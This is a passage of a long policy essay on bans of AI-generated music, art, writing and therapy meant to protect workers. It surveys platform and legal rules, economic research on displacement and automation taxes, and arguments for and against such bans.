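# Banning categories of AI output to protect workers: how well it works and what it costs

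## What it means to ban a category of AI output

Generative AI systems write text, draw pictures, compose songs and hold conversations, and much of their output competes with paid human work. Since the end of 2022, websites, record companies, prize bodies and a few legislatures have responded by banning some of it. An output-category ban is a rule that forbids making, selling, showing or rewarding a particular kind of AI-made work, such as songs, illustrations or answers to programming questions. The ban applies because of how the work was made, regardless of its quality or which AI tool was used.

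The word "ban" covers very different measures. In November 2026 the streaming service Tidal announced that from 9 December it would reject and remove every wholly AI-generated track (Giella, 2026, *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*). Ten days later YouTube stopped paying one kind of royalty on such tracks but left them up (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*). Both companies cited human artists' income as a reason.

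### Neighbouring rules

Four other kinds of rule deal with the same worry, and public argument often runs them together with bans.

A training rule governs which existing works a developer may use to build an AI model. A developer could license every recording it trains on and still put a million songs on the market. A ban on AI songs would not restrict what developers train on. A limit on an employer's use of AI, such as those unions negotiate, covers only that employer's dealings with its own staff, so a rival outside the contract can still sell machine-written scripts. A labelling duty lets the work circulate as long as the audience can find out where it came from. Under the human-authorship requirement, only a person's own creative contribution can receive copyright. Anyone may still make and sell AI work, but the seller can't use copyright to stop others copying the machine-made part.

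The United Musicians and Allied Workers (UMAW) made three separate demands in a statement of 12 October 2026. It called on every level of the industry to label music fully created by AI, on streaming platforms to refuse such music, and on Congress to require direct payment to human recording artists, and only to them. Only the call for platforms to refuse the music is a ban on a category of output. But UMAW describes the music it objects to as the product of systems that developers trained without consent, so a literal reading would allow a track from a fully licensed system.

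That blend of output rule and training rule is common in music, and the difference between the two matters to a working musician. If a platform excludes songs because they were made with an unlicensed tool, the exclusion ends once the tool's developer buys a licence, and the songs compete with the musician's own again. A ban on the whole category of output would exclude them even then.

### The four choices

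Anyone who writes a ban on a category of AI output has to decide who imposes it, which outputs it covers, how much AI assistance it allows, and what it denies to work that falls under it.

How far a ban reaches depends on who imposes it. A legislature binds everyone within its borders. A platform binds only its users, but it can act very fast. *DLsite, Ci-en, pixiv FANBOX, Fantia Ban AI-Generated Content* (Pineda, 2023) reports that these four Japanese sites for artists and their fans banned or restricted AI-generated content within two days of one another in May 2023. All four called the measure temporary. A chart compiler or prize jury has narrower power, since it controls who receives an honour but not whether the work can be sold.

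A ban usually applies to particular media. The ban at DLsite and Ci-en applied to manga, computer illustrations, videos and related content. Yelp's applies to reviews of businesses. The ban at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, covers everything users post except the text of their own profiles.

Most of the difficulty in defining a ban lies in deciding how much AI use to tolerate. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public rules of 40 popular social media platforms as they stood between April and June 2025. Only nine platforms explicitly defined AI-generated content or related terms, and their definitions disagree. TikTok's covers any image, video or audio generated or modified by machine learning. Pixiv, a large Japanese site for illustration, manga and novels, counts a work as AI-generated only if AI carried out all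 or most of the production. Yelp forbids reviewers to use a chatbot even to revise a draft, and Stack Overflow bars AI-assisted posts as well as AI-generated ones.

Medium, a site where writers earn money from paying readers, draws the line somewhere in between. Its email, reprinted in Adpulp's *Medium Separates from the AI Pack*, defines AI-generated writing as text produced mostly by an AI program with little or no editing or fact-checking, and exempts outlining tools and spelling and grammar checkers. Some mixed work falls between the two. Plagiarism Today's *Medium Sets New Policies on AI-Generated Writing* noted that writers had to disclose AI-assisted passages near the top of a story, and found it unclear whether a story with such passages could earn money. Any line causes some trouble for workers. If it is loose, a seller can generate a piece, retouch it and call it human work, while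 a strict line catches workers who wrote most of a piece themselves.

Finally, a ban may prohibit making AI output, selling it, being paid for it, displaying it or entering it for prizes. It would take a law to stop a person from generating a song at home, but platforms can withhold an audience or money. In 2025 few did either. Of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues examined, 27 had explicit rules on AI content and 18 addressed disclosure and labels. Five restricted posting in some way, but only Stack Overflow and Yelp prohibited AI content across the whole site. Six limited earning from it, and three of those (Medium, Pixiv and Reddit) forbade earning outright.

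Music services have moved a long way since that count. The table sets out how nine current bans settle the four choices.

| Who imposes it | Outputs covered | Machine help tolerated | What it denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | All posts except profile text | None | Display |
| Yelp | Reviews | None, even for revision | Display |
| Medium | Writing | Outlining, spelling and grammar checks | Pay and promotion |
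| Pixiv | Commissions and fan-supported work | Anything short of "all or most" of production | Pay |
| YouTube | Songs | Help with writing or producing | Subscription royalties |
| Bandcamp | Music and other audio | Less than a "substantial part" | Display and sale |
| Tidal | Music | Anything short of a wholly AI-generated track | Display and royalties |
| ARIA (Australian charts) | Recordings | A supporting role | Chart places and awards |
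| State of Illinois | Therapy | Administrative and supporting tasks | Provision of the service |

### Bans on earning and on posting

Since 1 May 2024, Medium has barred AI-generated stories from the paywall of its Partner Program, through which it pays writers, whether or not the writer discloses the AI. The same text may stay on the site unpaid, with little distribution. The company's initial policy, in January 2023, was broadly permissive. Gao and colleagues found that the ban on earning was still in place in 2025 and that writers expelled from the programme for breaking it could not appeal.

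Pixiv likewise allows AI pictures on its main site, where users must label them and viewers can filter them out, but bars them from its paid services. In a notice of 12 May 2023, pixiv (2023) said that people on Requests, its commission service, were using AI alone to fill requests much faster than an artist could. It also said that buyers were sending one request to several AI sellers, then cancelling them all once one seller accepted. Sellers could not offer new terms for AI work from 22 May or accept requests for it from 29 May. FANBOX, the company's service for regular support from fans, introduced a similar rule, with warnings, hidden posts and suspended accounts as penalties; Lada prints the statement in *Pixiv FANBOX Bans AI Art ‘for the Time Being’*. Both notices used the phrase "for the time being", but two years later Gao and colleagues still listed Pixiv among the platforms that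 prohibit earning from AI content.

YouTube's measure is the newest and among the mildest. *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) reported it on 4 December 2026, along with new protections for musicians. Fully AI-generated songs still earn advertising money but no longer get a share of subscription revenue from YouTube Music and YouTube Premium. Musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song still receive both. Waleed Diab, the YouTube executive who announced the change, said that low-effort AI music was pulling money away from human artists. According to Constantin, he also said that the financial effect on artists so far was not significant, which would make the rule mainly a precaution.

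In January 2026 Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to listeners, banned music made "wholly or in substantial part" by generative AI. Engadget's *Bandcamp prohibits music made ‘wholly or in substantial part’ by AI* reports that its staff may remove a track on suspicion. Tidal decided in June 2026 to tag fully AI-generated tracks and pay them no royalties. By November its music lead, Robert Andersen, had concluded that this was not enough, and the company decided to delete about 29 million songs. Tidal still allows AI-assisted tracks, so its ban is looser than Bandcamp's. A song with a generated backing track and a human singer might well be allowed on Tidal but removed from Bandcamp.

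Some bans of this kind aren't meant to protect workers. Stack Overflow gives two reasons for its ban: AI answers can be wrong, and a user who wanted one could have asked a chatbot directly. Most of the site's contributors are unpaid.

### Charts and awards

On 29 July 2026 a group of music companies, including all three majors (Universal, Sony and Warner) and independents such as Believe, BMG and Concord, proposed that official charts exclude some recordings made with generative AI. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* lists the six criteria, every one of which a recording would have to meet:

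- any generative AI service behind it is properly authorised and lawful;
- it is substantially human made;
- it raises no concern about manipulation of streams or charts;
- it complies with the law, including copyright and personality rights;
- its release does not breach the AI service's own terms;
- consumers receive an appropriate signal that its makers used AI.

Only the requirement of substantial human making bans a category of output. The demand for authorised services indirectly imposes a rule on training, and the demand for a signal is a labelling duty. The companies have a commercial interest in combining the three, since they are also licensing AI music services they choose. Universal and Warner have both reached licensing deals with Udio, a song generator they had sued in 2024. As such deals spread, the authorisation test will exclude less and less, so any restriction will increasingly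 depend on the test of human making.

Within a month, ARIA (2026), the trade body that compiles Australia's official charts, made wholly AI-generated tracks ineligible from the chart dated 31 August. It said it was applying global principles from IFPI, the record industry's international federation. Under the rules it announced, humans must have contributed substantially to making a recording that uses AI, and there must be no concern about manipulation. The announcement omits the test of whether the tools were authorised. ARIA can later remove a track from the charts, withdraw its sales accreditations and ask for a number-one award back, and an artist can dispute the decision with evidence. A recording that is ineligible for the charts is also ineligible for an ARIA Award.

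An Australian producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer", with AI-generated vocals and drums, is a hard case for ARIA's rule. It had already spent 16 weeks in the Australian top 20, according to PBS's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026). ARIA takes its definitions from a labelling standard that the industry announced in July, under which an AI-produced lead vocal is enough to make a track "AI-generated". DW, the German broadcaster, describes the test as whether AI created all or the main creative elements. A person chose the song and built the arrangement, so the record is hardly "wholly AI-generated", but it may well count as "AI-generated" under the standard. Disputes under the rule will probably involve records like this one.

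A chart rule doesn't directly take money from anyone. A song excluded from the chart can still be streamed and earn money, but its maker loses publicity. ARIA has asked radio stations to adopt similar rules, which would increase the maker's losses.

### Laws that reserve a service to people

Legislatures have so far restricted AI services and mostly left AI-generated songs and pictures alone. The clearest example is an Illinois statute of August 2025, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. It bars anyone from offering or advertising therapy in the state, including therapy by an internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it talk with clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. A breach carries a penalty of up to $10,000. In announcing the law, the state's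 licensing department said it was meant to keep patients away from unqualified AI products and to protect the jobs of the state's mental health workers.

That double purpose puts the Illinois law close to a different family of bans, those aimed at harm. Since 2 December 2026 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Nobody's occupation is at stake in these bans. The two families differ in whether the same output would be acceptable if a person had made it by hand. A fake nude of a real woman wrongs her no matter who makes it. A pop song or a fantasy illustration wrongs nobody, so a ban on the AI version rests on how the work affects competitors or the character of the place that hosts it. A ban on nudification succeeds if there are fewer victims, while a ban meant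 to protect workers succeeds only if it improves their working lives in some observable way.

### What "protecting workers" can mean

A ban's effect on workers can show up in at least four measures: the number of jobs, the hours of paid work, earnings, and the number of beginners entering the field. Most illustrators on Pixiv are not employees, so a count of jobs would miss nearly everything that happens to them. A ban might also maintain the earnings of established artists while doing nothing for newcomers. The effect on beginners is the hardest to judge, because AI can take the small, cheap commissions they would have learned from but can also help them get started. Gao and colleagues cite research in which generative AI lowered the barriers for new creators.

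The number of AI works, the figure platforms most like to publish, measures none of the four. Tidal said that 43 per cent of the tracks it received over 90 days were wholly AI-generated, but also that 96 per cent of AI songs had never been played, so those songs took no listeners from anyone. Deezer, a French streaming service, took in nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, yet Music Business Worldwide puts such tracks at between 1 and 3 per cent of Deezer's streams.

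Suppose a service divides a fixed pot of subscription money according to plays, and AI tracks account for 2 per cent of the plays that earn money. Excluding them raises every human artist's payout by about 2 per cent (1 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.02), or $20 for someone who earns $1,000 a year from the service. A composer of background music who has lost half her listeners to AI tracks gets the same 2 per cent from a rule that denies only pay, as YouTube's does for subscriptions, because the tracks stay on the service and those listeners keep playing them. A rule that removes the tracks might bring the listeners back. Two bans with the same stated purpose can therefore differ greatly in whom they help, and an average over all musicians would hide that difference.

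Whatever the measure, a ban should be judged against what would have happened without it. Comparing the year before with the year after can mislead in either direction. After a site bans AI pictures, illustrators' income may keep falling because clients elsewhere are switching to AI. The ban may still have worked if income would have fallen further without it. Income may also rise after a ban simply because the site was already growing.

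Nobody can observe the world without the ban, so researchers estimate it. A common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that an event hit with the change in a similar group that it did not:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* compares illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv. The launch of a prominent image generator exposed illustrators to direct competition but affected comic artists less, because a comic needs a consistent style from panel to panel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that illustrators went from 10 uploads a month to 7 while comic artists went from 10 to 9. Illustrators lost 3 uploads, but 1 of those may reflect something that affected everyone on the site, so the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 2 uploads a month.

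The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if the event had never occurred. It also needs a comparison group that the event didn't affect, but comic artists were only less affected by AI, not necessarily unaffected. The subtraction removes any harm that both groups suffered, so the estimate may be too small.

Comparing a site that bans AI pictures with a similar site that doesn't can overstate the ban's benefit, because sellers of AI pictures may move from the first site to the second. Suppose artists' earnings stay at 100 on the site with the ban and fall from 100 to 90 on the other. The difference is 10 points, but if the sellers who moved caused 4 of the points lost on the second site, the ban saved its own artists only 6 points and lowered artists' earnings on the other site by 4.

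## The case for banning AI output to protect workers

Some organisations of artists, writers and musicians want AI work kept out of their markets altogether, however much its developers pay. In May 2023 the artist Molly Crabapple and the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting published an open letter asking publishers and newsrooms to pledge not to use AI images "to replace human-made art" (ArtDependence, *Restrict AI Illustration from Publishing*, 2023). Two years later about 70 writers, including Lauren Groff, R.F. Kuang and Dennis Lehane, asked the five biggest American publishers to promise that they "will never release books that were created by machines" (Lit Hub, *Against AI*). UMAW similarly demands that streaming platforms refuse AI music.

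Other unions want protections other than a ban. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which represents musicians in the United States and Canada, is campaigning for consent, credit and pay when AI developers use its members' recordings. Its campaign page, *Human Made Human Paid*, reads, "We are not here to fight technology".

The letters that seek exclusion also accuse AI developers of theft. Most of the writers' detailed pledges concern tools "that stole from our authors", so they would not cover a tool whose developer had bought licences. Even if every developer paid for its training data, advocates could still argue for exclusion from five premises, each of which could be false on its own: that AI work replaces human work, that it costs too little for people to compete on price, that people who lose a trade can't quickly learn another, that human-made work has value beyond its price,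 and that a flat rule is easier to defend than a series of bargains.

### Substitution and price

Generated images reduce illustrators' income only when people use them in place of pictures they would have paid an illustrator to draw. Crabapple's letter says this was already happening with book covers and editorial illustration in 2023. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* reports that the Association of Illustrators found more illustrators losing work and income in 2026, and that AI was changing how clients structure and value commissions. Such a survey records what illustrators believe, and clients seldom explain whether they stopped commissioning work because they switched to AI or because they cut their budgets. Studies that compare groups of creators on the same platform are better at separating these two causes.

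AI output can displace a large share of workers' jobs even if most of it displaces nothing, as critics of a ban can argue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clients commission 1,000 illustrations a month at $120 each. Clients then start using an image generator for 300 of those jobs, and people also use it to make 5,000 pictures that they would never have paid $120 for. A ban could return at most 300 commissions to illustrators, and it would deprive other people of the 5,000 pictures. Advocates can accept that this loss counts against the ban and still argue that displacement is real, because illustrators have lost 30 per cent of their commissions.

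*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which many creative professionals were fairly unconcerned about being replaced, because they thought AI could not match the quality of human work. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and that confidence also assumes that buyers insist on quality. The writers' letter calls AI prose cheap and simple, yet says that cheaper AI imitations have already sidelined audiobook narrators. If that is right, buyers with routine jobs to fill will often settle for adequate work.

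The advocates don't expect workers to adapt by charging less, because AI output is too cheap to compete with on price. Crabapple's letter puts the cost of a generated image at "a few pennies or for free". An illustrator who needs six hours for a picture and $20 an hour to live on can't charge less than $120 for long. Even at half that price, her picture would cost more than a thousand times as much as a five-cent image. The letter predicts that only a small elite will stay in business, selling human drawing as a luxury.

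An illustrator could use the tools herself. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a family of open copyright licences, published a letter in which more than 70 artists who work with generative AI said that many artists benefit from the technology. If AI cuts her time on a picture from six hours to one, she can charge $20 instead of $120 and earn the same hourly rate. But illustrators as a group then keep their paid hours only if clients order six times as many pictures. An advertiser might want many more versions of an image, but a book still needs only one cover.

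Because AI text is easy to produce, it also takes up the time of the firms that receive it. IFWG Publishing's *A Public Announcement Concerning Generative AI* (2026) describes a growing number of partly or wholly AI-written submissions and the time its editors lose rejecting them. IFWG, a small publisher of speculative fiction, gives no count and says it doesn't need one to see the increase. This is weak support for a ban, because IFWG already rejects such work, and a ban would save editors time only if it discouraged people from submitting.

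### How long displaced workers take to recover

Losing a trade does more harm when people can't soon find another. Schneider's research on hand spinning in Britain is among the best evidence that new machines can put large numbers of people out of work for a long time. Many who study economics and its history, including the Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr, doubt that this has ever happened, as Schneider notes in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. The optimistic view is that cheaper goods leave buyers with money to spend on other things, and that this spending creates jobs for those who lost theirs.

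Around 1770, about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, spun wool, cotton or flax into yarn by hand. Nearly all were women, and many did it in the months when farms had no work for them. Machines raised a spinner's output more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Workers attacked some of the early machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines.

Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared what observers wrote about women's work in particular places. Arthur Young, a writer on farming who toured England around 1770, found that work for women was widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes similar questions. Of the 1,563 that replied, 14 per cent had no work for women, 34 per cent had little or only irregular work, and 19 per cent had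 only seasonal work, though the last two groups partly overlap. Among the places that appear in both sources, more than 40 per cent had spinning around 1770 and none had it in the 1830s, when half had little or irregular work for women.

The new technology created far fewer jobs than it destroyed. In 1851 the factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider's earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the effects from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s, by which time a woman who was 20 when they began would have been about 70.

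The parishes' answers in 1834 described places rather than individuals, so they can't show how many women moved into other jobs or whether any one spinner went without work for fifty years. Frederick Eden, who surveyed the poor in 1797, found only a handful of places with little or seasonal work, although machines were by then doing much of the cotton spinning. Changes in farming and population may account for part of what the parishes reported. Still, several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked, and the comparison of matched places is evidence against a quick recovery.

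Schneider calls the case atypical because spinning employed so large a share of the workforce and productivity jumped so much. Illustrators and musicians make up a far smaller share, so the rest of the economy could absorb them more easily, unless AI displaces many other occupations at the same time. The jump in productivity may be comparable, since an image generator produces in seconds a picture that takes hours by hand. Like today's freelancers, spinners combined several sources of income. Many of them lost paid hours rather than a whole livelihood, which a count of the unemployed would miss.

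The history of weaving, the next stage of cloth-making, is a good reply to Schneider. Allen, in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, describes how factory spinning made yarn cheap in the 1780s and sharply raised demand for hand-loom weavers, whose earnings rose. Counting only the spinners' losses misses this gain, which a ban on spinning machines would have prevented. But cheap yarn did not restore the spinners' work, the new work often went to other people, and the weavers fell into poverty and unemployment when the power loom spread.

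### The economic case for slowing a technology

If workers take decades to recover, slower adoption could spare them harm even when the technology is worth having in the end. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows how the case for slowing adoption can hold even for a government that places no value on equality.

Their model has two occupations, and firms can automate only one of them. Automation lowers wages in that occupation. Workers can move to the other, but the chance to move comes at random, some spend time unemployed or retraining, and everyone who moves permanently loses some productivity. These workers expect to earn more later, so they would like to borrow in the meantime, but lenders limit how much they can borrow. Each firm ignores its effect on them because its own investment doesn't noticeably change the wage. Together, however, firms lower the wage in the years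 when displaced workers are poorest and can't borrow more.

The problem arises because displaced workers and firms value time differently. A dollar that arrives at time *t* is worth this much to a worker today:

weight = e^(−ρt) × u′(c_t) ÷ u′(c_0)

Here ρ measures impatience, c_t is what the worker consumes at time *t*, and u′ is the extra well-being from one more dollar, which shrinks as consumption grows. Suppose that u′(c) = 1/c², and that a displaced worker lives on $30,000 now and expects $40,000 in five years. Ignoring impatience, a dollar in five years is worth (30/40)², or about 56 cents, to her today. A firm facing an interest rate of 2 per cent values the same dollar at 91 cents. If a change costs her $1 now and brings her $1.30 in five years, that $1.30 is worth $1.18 today at the firm's rate but $0.73 at hers, so the change is a gain by the firm's valuation and a loss by her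 own. If she could borrow freely, she would borrow against her later income until the two valuations matched.

The remedy in the model is a temporary tax on investment in automation. Beraja and Zorzi fitted a richer version of the model to the American economy, using data on occupational wages since 1980. The best tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final extent. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations 0.08 per cent. The net gain to society is 0.20 per cent. When they made the machines wear out twice as fast, to imitate AI software, the net gain was almost the same, at 0.19 per cent.

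The government could instead pay displaced workers and let the technology spread. Beraja and Zorzi agree that transfers would remove the need for the tax if they fully relieved the limits on borrowing. But they calculate that wage supplements that helped displaced workers as much as the tax would cost about $19,000 per displaced worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. Taxes on the other workers would cover only part of that, leaving a gap of about $923 billion. The existing American programme for workers displaced by trade costs $27.6 billion on the same long-run basis.

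Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, base their case for taxing robots on inequality rather than borrowing. If a government could pay a lump sum to everyone who lost out, or tax each kind of labour at its own rate, it should share out the gains and leave robots untaxed. But real income taxes depend on earnings, not occupation, so an illustrator on $40,000 pays the same tax as a bookkeeper on $40,000. Because the government can't direct help to the people robots displace, it may do better to tax the robots, which changes wages before income tax applies. They call this "predistribution". The tax also leads firms to use fewer robots than would be most productive, so the best rate is the one at which a slightly higher tax would do as much harm as good.

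They can find that rate without a full account of how robots and workers divide up tasks. They mainly need to know how much robots change wages at each level of the income distribution, which other economists had estimated for the United States. Dizikes (2022) reports in *Should we tax robots?* that the published result is a tax of between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. The rate could fall as robots spread, because each additional robot would affect wages less. Werning says people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

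Both papers concern taxes or the pace of adoption, and neither supports a permanent ban. Beraja and Zorzi's tax ends once workers have had time to move. In the working-paper version of their study, Costinot and Werning conclude that technological progress is "always welcome" even when a government's tax tools are limited. A ban is also much more restrictive than a policy that slows adoption. If automation approached its final extent at a constant rate, it would get 35 per cent of the way in a decade with a half-life of 16 years and 27 per cent with a half-life of 22 years, while a ban that worked would hold it at zero.

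It is also doubtful that taxes of this size would help illustrators. Robots are expensive, so a tax of a few per cent can change a firm's decision to buy one, but a seven per cent tax on a five-cent picture adds only about a third of a cent. A supporter of a ban could argue that only a prohibition will slow a technology that costs almost nothing to adopt, and that a temporary one, as pixiv's was meant to be, would fit the economists' reasoning. But Beraja and Zorzi calculate the gains from slowing a technology, and nobody has shown that halting one for a fixed period would produce the same gains.

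### The worth of human making

Economists' models count what people consume, but the open letters are also about something that money might not replace. In their letter, the writers say that "only a human being can speak to and understand another human being", and describe books as made out of their authors' losses, children and love affairs. Anny Shaw, a critic and art-market editor, similarly says art is valuable because it expresses shared experience and preserves memory, not because it is produced efficiently.

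The argument for a ban depends on whether this value is to the maker, the audience or the wider culture.

Writers and artists value the work itself as well as the income, and losing paid work can deprive them of both. They could still write or draw without pay, but most people can't write novels to a professional standard in the evenings after another job. Compensation for lost sales might pay a novelist's rent without giving her a reason to write the next book or an editor to work on it with her. This is a serious argument, though it applies to any satisfying trade that a machine takes over, including many whose loss the public accepted.

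Readers who want books written by people can choose them, provided they can tell which ones they are. This is a stronger argument for labels than for a ban. Crabapple's letter argues, however, that AI images will train consumers to accept pictures with no personal vision in them, but it offers no evidence that tastes change this way. The claim is also awkward for supporters of a ban, because acting on it would mean publishers overruling what readers may come to prefer.

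The cultural argument is the most useful to advocates of a ban, because neither labelling AI output nor compensating artists fully answers it. Later artists learn from today's work and depart from it, but someone buying a cheap picture has no reason to consider that. If cheap images leave too few people able to make a career of illustration, everyone loses something that no single buyer chose to give up. The writers make a related point when they speak of a duty to make space for new writers. Artists who use AI can object that their work is part of the culture too, and Creative Commons says that some of them have faced harassment and even death threats. A ban limited to wholly generated work, like Tidal's, partly answers their objection because it still allows people to use AI as one tool among several.

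The claim that human work has special worth is most convincing for novels, songs and pictures that express somebody's view of the world, but buyers seem most likely to switch to AI for stock images, background music and product descriptions, where few of them care who made them. A ban that covered only the most expressive work would therefore protect the people in least danger. Extending it to routine work would have to be justified mainly by the harm to workers' incomes, because the argument from worth is much weaker there.

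### A flat rule or a series of bargains

The case for a flat rule over negotiating terms for each use of AI is that workers tend to be the weakest party in those negotiations, or absent from them. Paste's *Musicians union sues UMG and Warner Music over AI use* reported in June 2026 that the AFM had sued over the licensing of music to Suno and Udio, two AI song generators. According to the AFM, the record companies licensed vast catalogues and paid the musicians nothing, in breach of their contract. If the union is right, even an organised workforce with a contract can go unpaid when its recordings are licensed. A streaming service that refuses generated songs protects musicians without requiring them to track who licensed what to whom.

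Members may also distrust a compromise. In October 2026 the Society of Authors, which represents British writers, withdrew from its own Ethical AI Charter about a week after launching it, according to The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash*. Conditions for acceptable use imply that some use is acceptable, and members who want none will probably object to that, so an organisation has less to explain if its position is "No AI books".

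A flat rule gives other people more to define, however. The petition that accompanies UMAW's statement concedes that the definition of AI music is "a moving target", but still demands that platforms reject such music outright. An advocate can reply that many rules have clear cases as well as unclear ones. A song generated entirely from a one-line prompt is AI music under any definition, and such songs cost the least to make in bulk. That defence works only for a narrow ban. If the ban also covers songs with some human work in them, somebody has to judge how much is enough, which brings back the case-by-case argument that the flat rule was meant to avoid.

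Jane Friedman, who analyses the publishing business, raises a more practical difficulty in the subtitle of *Authors ask publishers to stand with them against AI*. She writes that blanket prohibitions will not save the industry and that the biggest publishers are unlikely to adopt them. The signatories of Lit Hub's letter seem to have expected that publishers might refuse, because they also say that their future contracts will reflect their demands as far as possible. This is still bargaining, and it suits authors whose books a publisher needs. A first-time novelist has no such leverage and would gain more from a promise that covered every book the publisher releases.

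## The case against banning AI output

A ban on AI-written books would shut out many first-time authors, because newcomers use AI much more than established writers. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran detection software on ebooks sold on Amazon. They found AI text in more than 40 per cent of books released by new authors between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 10 per cent of those by previously published authors.

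Opponents of bans include economists, free-speech lawyers and artists who work with AI. They argue that a ban protects people already in a trade but harms newcomers and buyers, and that income support or retraining would help displaced workers more directly.

### What buyers gain

AI lets buyers have pictures they would never have commissioned. The economist Jon Murphy, for example, generated a cartoon of his bowling team for Econlib's *The Future of Art with AI*. He expects AI to take over casual uses while people keep most of the valuable work, and he accepts that artists near the line between the two will lose out. He expects people to keep that work partly because AI is bad at working out what a client wants. He wrote that in August 2025, and the line will move toward more valuable work as the tools improve.

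Reimers and Waldfogel put a number on the gain for readers. Monthly releases of new ebooks nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. They estimated consumer surplus, the value that readers get from books beyond what they pay, with and without the AI titles. In the simplest version of their model, the surplus from a set of books is proportional to:

ln(1 + Σ e^(δ_j))

δ_j measures the appeal of book j, e^(δ_j) is proportional to the number of readers it attracts, and the 1 represents everything else people could do with their time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 human-written books each contribute 0.01 to the sum. The surplus is ln 2, or about 0.69. If 100 AI books are added and each attracts a tenth as many readers as a human-written one, the surplus rises to ln 2.1, or about 0.74, so doubling the number of books makes readers about 7 per cent better off.

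In the full model, one book can also be a closer substitute for another book than for a different pastime. The estimated gain from AI books is 0.4 per cent in 2023, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent, depending on how interchangeable books are. AI books tend to be cheaper than others, but they attract fewer readers and lower ratings. The influx did not improve the quality of the 200 most popular new titles in each category each month. Readers gained mostly from a larger supply of modestly good books.

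None of this measures what authors lost. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before the influx released more books after 2023, whereas studies of image markets found that AI gave buyers more variety while displacing human-made pictures. But an author can publish more and still earn less. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass reports a study of 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon between 2023 and mid-2026. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20 per cent of the titles and earned about 11 per cent of the revenue. Books without AI text lost the most places in the top sales ranks in the genres where AI use was most common.

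The same researchers found that the catalogue grew 38-fold while quarterly sales grew only 7-fold. That comparison exaggerates the damage, because old titles pile up in a catalogue and sell less each year even without AI. The loss of top ranks is better evidence that AI books took sales from human authors.

### People who make work with AI

A ban also takes income from people who earn it with AI. The artists whose letter Creative Commons published describe themselves as professionals who use the tools "to help us put soul in our work", and many trained in traditional media. One signatory, Tim Boucher, has written hundreds of books with AI and reports earning thousands of dollars from them. Krass mentions Coral Hart, who published 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies. Hart's income matters as much as any other novelist's, but a supporter of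 a ban would point out that someone who publishes 200 books in a year competes with many other authors for the same readers.

The argument against a ban is more sympathetic when AI gives someone an ability they would otherwise lack. Boston College's *One Step Forward or One Step Back?* (2023) describes Sean Aaberg, a disabled artist for whom AI is the best way to make something like the art he used to make by hand. The article criticises the US Copyright Office for refusing to protect such work. Aaberg can still sell a picture without copyright, so a ban on selling it would harm him more than that refusal does.

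Disabled artists disagree about the argument that AI makes art more accessible. Hayward, Vincenzi and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Disabled Visual Artists Use GenAI Tools for Business?*, found that AI could make these artists more productive and reduce their cognitive load, but that they also feared losing work to it. Art Crime Archive's *Accessibility or Exploitation?* reports that many disabled artists publicly reject the accessibility argument. It cites people such as Sally Gardner, a dyslexic author and illustrator who has won awards for her writing. Her career shows that dyslexia need not stop someone from writing, but it is weak evidence about people who can no longer draw.

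A platform could exempt disabled artists from its ban, but they would then have to prove a disability to post a picture. Bans can also hurt disabled artists who never use AI. The artist behind the petition *Protect Disabled Artists From False AI Accusations* describes being thrown off several platforms over such accusations.

### Free expression in American law

In the United States, opponents of a government ban can appeal to the First Amendment, which stops the government, but not private companies, from abridging freedom of speech. Of the nine bans in the table, only the Illinois therapy law was passed by an American government. A platform that refuses AI songs can claim the amendment's protection itself, since the Supreme Court treats a platform's choice of what to carry as a form of editorial control.

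A court reviewing a law against AI songs would first have to decide whether the songs are protected speech. Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI + 1A* that they are, mainly because of the audience's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it overturned a bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book, because booksellers held responsible for every book in the shop would stock fewer, leaving the public less to read. Barthold concludes that people have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that the government can't get around it by restricting the supplier.

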